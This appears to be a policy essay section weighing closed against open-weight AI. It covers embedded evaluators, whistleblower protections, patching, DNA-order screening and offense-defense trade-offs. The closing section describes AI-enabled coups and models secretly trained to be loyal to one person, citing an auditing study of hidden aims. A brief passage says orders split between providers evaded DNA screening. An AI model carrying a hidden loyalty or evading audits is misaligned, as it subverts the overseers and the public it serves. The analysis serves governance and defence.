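| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
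| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models used only in-house |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an uncensored report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about in-house models matters most in a centralized world, because the public may not know that such a model exists. Under these terms, Transluce could report a problem with such a model to the board committee but not to the public.

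OpenAI also restricts conversations with its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

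Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but judges that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that Goodfire, which will examine the internals of OpenAI's models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and he compares this arrangement to contract work. The arrangement still shows that outside specialists can have white-box access to a closed model when the provider wants them to.

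These programmes can also uncover information that isn't in a model's weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and on how staff respond to an alarm. Outsiders can learn a lot about K3 by studying its weights, but they can't find out that way whether Moonshot's staff ignore warnings.

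Inside access is therefore a good way to oversee a company, but it can't adequately replace independent research. The Anthropic–METR and Apollo–OpenAI teams have twelve people in total. They can't take a model away and use it to protect a hospital, and they won't include a doctoral student with an unfashionable idea. More money could expand the programmes. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation, but acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund evaluators independently. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

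Two proposals would give more people access to powerful models. *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the most powerful models, or giving researchers a controlled environment where they can work with a model without holding its weights. Downloading is more useful, but one careless recipient could make the weights permanently public. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The leading companies currently don't release the weights of even their old models. As long as Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American models by only a few months, publishing a two-year-old American model would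 add little danger. In a fully centralized world, that model would be the most capable one anyone could download, and the companies would have a stronger case for refusing to release it.

Independent researchers and defenders who need their own copy of a model almost certainly get less than half the value in a centralized world that they would in an open-weight one, even with the programmes of 2026.

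### Employees who speak up

An employee can sometimes tell the public what an invited evaluator may not see or publish. Legal protection for employees who speak out matters most when a few companies hold the knowledge. Outsiders can check an open-weight developer's statements against the model itself, at least after release, but only insiders know about an alarming test of a model that stays inside the company. Concentration also makes speaking up riskier, because an employee fired by one leading company has few similar employers left to try.

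Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

California's SB 53 now forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or a manager. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds the same evidence, may not qualify. It also doesn't cover someone who goes straight to a newspaper. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. The EU's AI Act extends the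 bloc's general whistleblower law to breaches of the Act. That law includes contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public.

Many worrying decisions break no law. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would also protect people who report a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI, even if the failure was legal.

Whistleblowing can only partly replace outside research. Employees can reveal what the company knows, but they can't report a fault that nobody inside has found, and outsiders can't repeat the tests that employees describe. Whistleblower protections and embedded evaluators work better together, because a protected employee can tell the evaluators what to ask for.

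### Reducing harm without touching the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the other kind of outside measure in general terms. It traces harm through a series of steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy tries to influence the first two steps, which becomes harder as more developers appear and also blocks good uses. Adaptation means reducing the expected damage from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

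"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" distinguishes three ways that people outside the developer can reduce harm from AI. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence keeps harmful use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

| | Hacking | Invoice fraud | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Prosecute attackers | Prosecute fraudsters | Outlaw and investigate attempts to make one |
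| Defence | Patch software | Check the payee's name before a transfer | Screen orders for DNA |
| Remedy | Restore systems from backups | Recover or refund the money | Detect the outbreak, treat patients and produce vaccines |

Society would repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response and carry it out. Bernardi and colleagues define "resilience" as society's ability to keep doing this.

Rules can build such protection into payments. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't. This would interrupt many frauds in which a model impersonates a supplier and gives new bank details. In Britain, banks have had to refund most consumers and very small businesses for this kind of fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the bank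 that opened the fraudster's account now has a reason to check its customers more carefully.

### Patching

A software flaw stops being useful to an attacker after somebody finds it, the maker writes and ships a fix, and the owner of each machine installs the fix. AI has made finding flaws and writing fixes much faster. In August 2025, in the final of a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The models of 2026 are far better at finding flaws. Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have discovered thousands.

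Organisations have not started installing fixes faster to match. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found in 2025 that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the serious flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, and had taken a median of 32 days to do so. Google's security division, Mandiant, calculated that for flaws exploited in 2023, the first known attack came an average of five days after the patch, down from 32 days in the two years before. Both sets of figures mostly predate models that can turn a published fix into a working attack for about $1,000.

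The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, even though Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier. This was largely because the trusts' computers didn't have the fix or ran software too old to receive it by default. Better AI would have helped little, since the fix already existed and the hospitals needed staff, time and permission to install it. Whoever holds the leading AI models, governments can speed up the installation of fixes by requiring automatic updates and banning the sale of devices that nobody will maintain.

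### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still has to make it. The easiest way to get the genetic material is to order it from a company that manufactures DNA to specification. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous ones, have a human expert review any match, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material. These checks don't depend on whether the customer had help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

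Members of the main industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, screen orders voluntarily and say they account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. With the FBI's knowledge, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at MIT tested screening by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless by themselves, and some of the disguises were simple, such as splitting the sequence between orders.

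AI can also help attackers disguise sequences. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, in a project led by Microsoft, used protein-design models to rewrite 72 dangerous proteins into tens of thousands of variants with different sequences but possibly the same effect (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). Common screening programs missed many of them. After about ten months of work with the makers of these programs, the updated versions caught on average 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. Wittmann and colleagues tested this only on computers and made none of the proteins. They found a weakness and helped reduce it, which depended on researchers having the design models before somebody misused them.

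A detection rate of 97% applies only to orders placed with companies that run the updated software. If those companies handle 80% of orders, screening would catch about 78% (0.8 × 0.97) of dangerous orders placed at random. It would catch none from an attacker who finds a company that doesn't screen. Extending screening to the remaining 20% of the market therefore deserves more attention than detecting the last 3% of variants.

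Governments have been slow to close this gap. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. A rule that covers only orders would not apply to machines that print short pieces of DNA in a customer's own laboratory, so regulators would have to require the makers of those machines to build in screening.

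### How far these measures depend on who holds the model

Supporters of adaptation say that it works no matter who holds the model. This is nearly true for a single attack, because a patched server resists the same exploit from any source. But the total harm a measure prevents depends on the number of attacks.

As an invented example, suppose that open-weight models lead to 100 AI-assisted attacks a year, that a centralized provider's controls would cut this to 25, and that criminals commit another 60 attacks without AI in either world. A defence that stops 40% of all attacks would prevent 0.4 × 160 = 64 in the open-weight world and 0.4 × 85 = 34 in the centralized one, or 53% as many. If it worked only against AI-assisted attacks, it would prevent 40 and 10, or 25% as many. Patching and fraud controls are therefore a safer choice than defences built only for AI, because they also prevent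 ordinary crime and so remain useful even if AI misuse turns out to be rare.

Slowness is a more serious problem in the open-weight world, where defenders may have only the months before open models catch up. Developing a remedy can take even longer. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the first fully tested vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genome was published, which was a record. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut the time to 100 days. A contagious virus could still spread around the world in that time, so stockpiled masks and clean indoor air would have to protect people until a vaccine was ready.

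Other harms involve no step that a third party can check, such as a payment or a DNA order. Someone who uses a local image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate doesn't have to buy anything or break into a system. A platform can remove the pictures after somebody posts them, but it can't remove them from private messages or change the fact that people have seen them. Supporting the victim and prosecuting the culprit still help, though mostly after the damage is done.

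### Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models can make systems more secure because anyone can examine the models, while a closed model's safeguards can stop defenders from finding and fixing security holes. According to 鲍, in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf responded to the July attack by calling for open-weight models built for defence, which organisations would install before the next attack. Hugging Face has also set up a team to work on the safety of open models.

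On the other side, George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open-weight models now give anyone nearly the best capabilities with no safeguards, Stokel-Walker reports. Both men have a commercial interest in the debate, since Hugging Face distributes open models and CrowdStrike sells security.

The July case is good evidence that a defender can need an open-weight model, but one case can't show whether defenders or attackers gain more overall. The argument that anyone can examine open models is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can find faults by reading billions of weights the way programmers can by reading source code, and few developers have paid for the tests that would find the worst problems.

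For hacking, much depends on whether defenders install what they fix. If defenders find a share d of the flaws in some software, attackers independently find a share a, and owners install a share u of the fixes, then

share of flaws that attackers can use = a × (1 − u × d)

The table uses invented values for d and a, and compares perfect installation with Verizon's 54%.

| Situation | Defenders find | Attackers find | Usable if owners install every fix | Usable if they install 54% |
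|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, vetted defenders | 80% | 20% | 4% | 11% |
| Closed model that refuses defenders | 20% | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Open-weight model | 80% | 80% | 16% | 45% |
| Better open-weight model | 95% | 95% | 5% | 46% |

If owners installed every fix at once, a strong open-weight model would eventually favour defenders, because attackers would find few flaws left to exploit. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made this argument in general terms in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). If owners install only 54% of fixes, a better open model doesn't help defenders, because most of the flaws attackers find remain usable somewhere. A closed model helps defenders most in both cases, provided that the model's owner gives the right defenders access. If the owner refuses, much of that advantage disappears.

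The formula is crude. It doesn't account for differences in how much flaws matter, or for the new flaws that come with new code. It also leaves out that two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a software maker that scans its code before release. Still, the main disagreement it highlights is over patching speed. People who expect fast, automatic patching have good reason to be relaxed about open models that can hack, while people thinking of hospitals and factories, where patching is slower, don't.

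Attackers have a clearer advantage in biology than in hacking. Open-weight models give vaccine laboratories some help, but human bodies can't be patched like software, and defenders have to protect everyone while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The case for keeping the most dangerous abilities out of public models is therefore much stronger in biology.

### When the holder is the danger

Patches, DNA screening and bank checks are aimed at outsiders whom companies and the state want to stop. They do little about a provider or a government that misuses a model it controls lawfully, because such misuse need not involve exploiting a software flaw or ordering DNA. For example, a provider could favour its owner's political allies in millions of answers, and a state could use a model to read every citizen's messages.

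Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. A leader with advanced AI might need far fewer of them. Someone inside a developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and governments or armies might then adopt it without knowing. Anthropic's experiment with hidden aims, by Marks and colleagues, suggests that auditors with the weights and training data have a reasonable chance of finding such a loyalty, while customers who can only send prompts would probably miss it. The auditors in that experiment knew that something was wrong, though, and nobody had tried to disguise the evidence in the training data.

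Several independent organisations would need the right to inspect the provider's models, without the provider being able to choose the inspectors or keep their results on in-house models secret. The OpenAI pilots have neither protection. Protected whistleblowers, courts and elected legislatures also matter, as does a government's ability to buy from more than one provider.

Brookings warns that dominance by a few closed providers would concentrate power and let them shape regulation in their favour. Open-weight models reduce that danger somewhat, because customers can leave a provider they no longer trust. But a company or state with a better private model and many thousands more chips to run it on would still have a large advantage over everyone using the public one.
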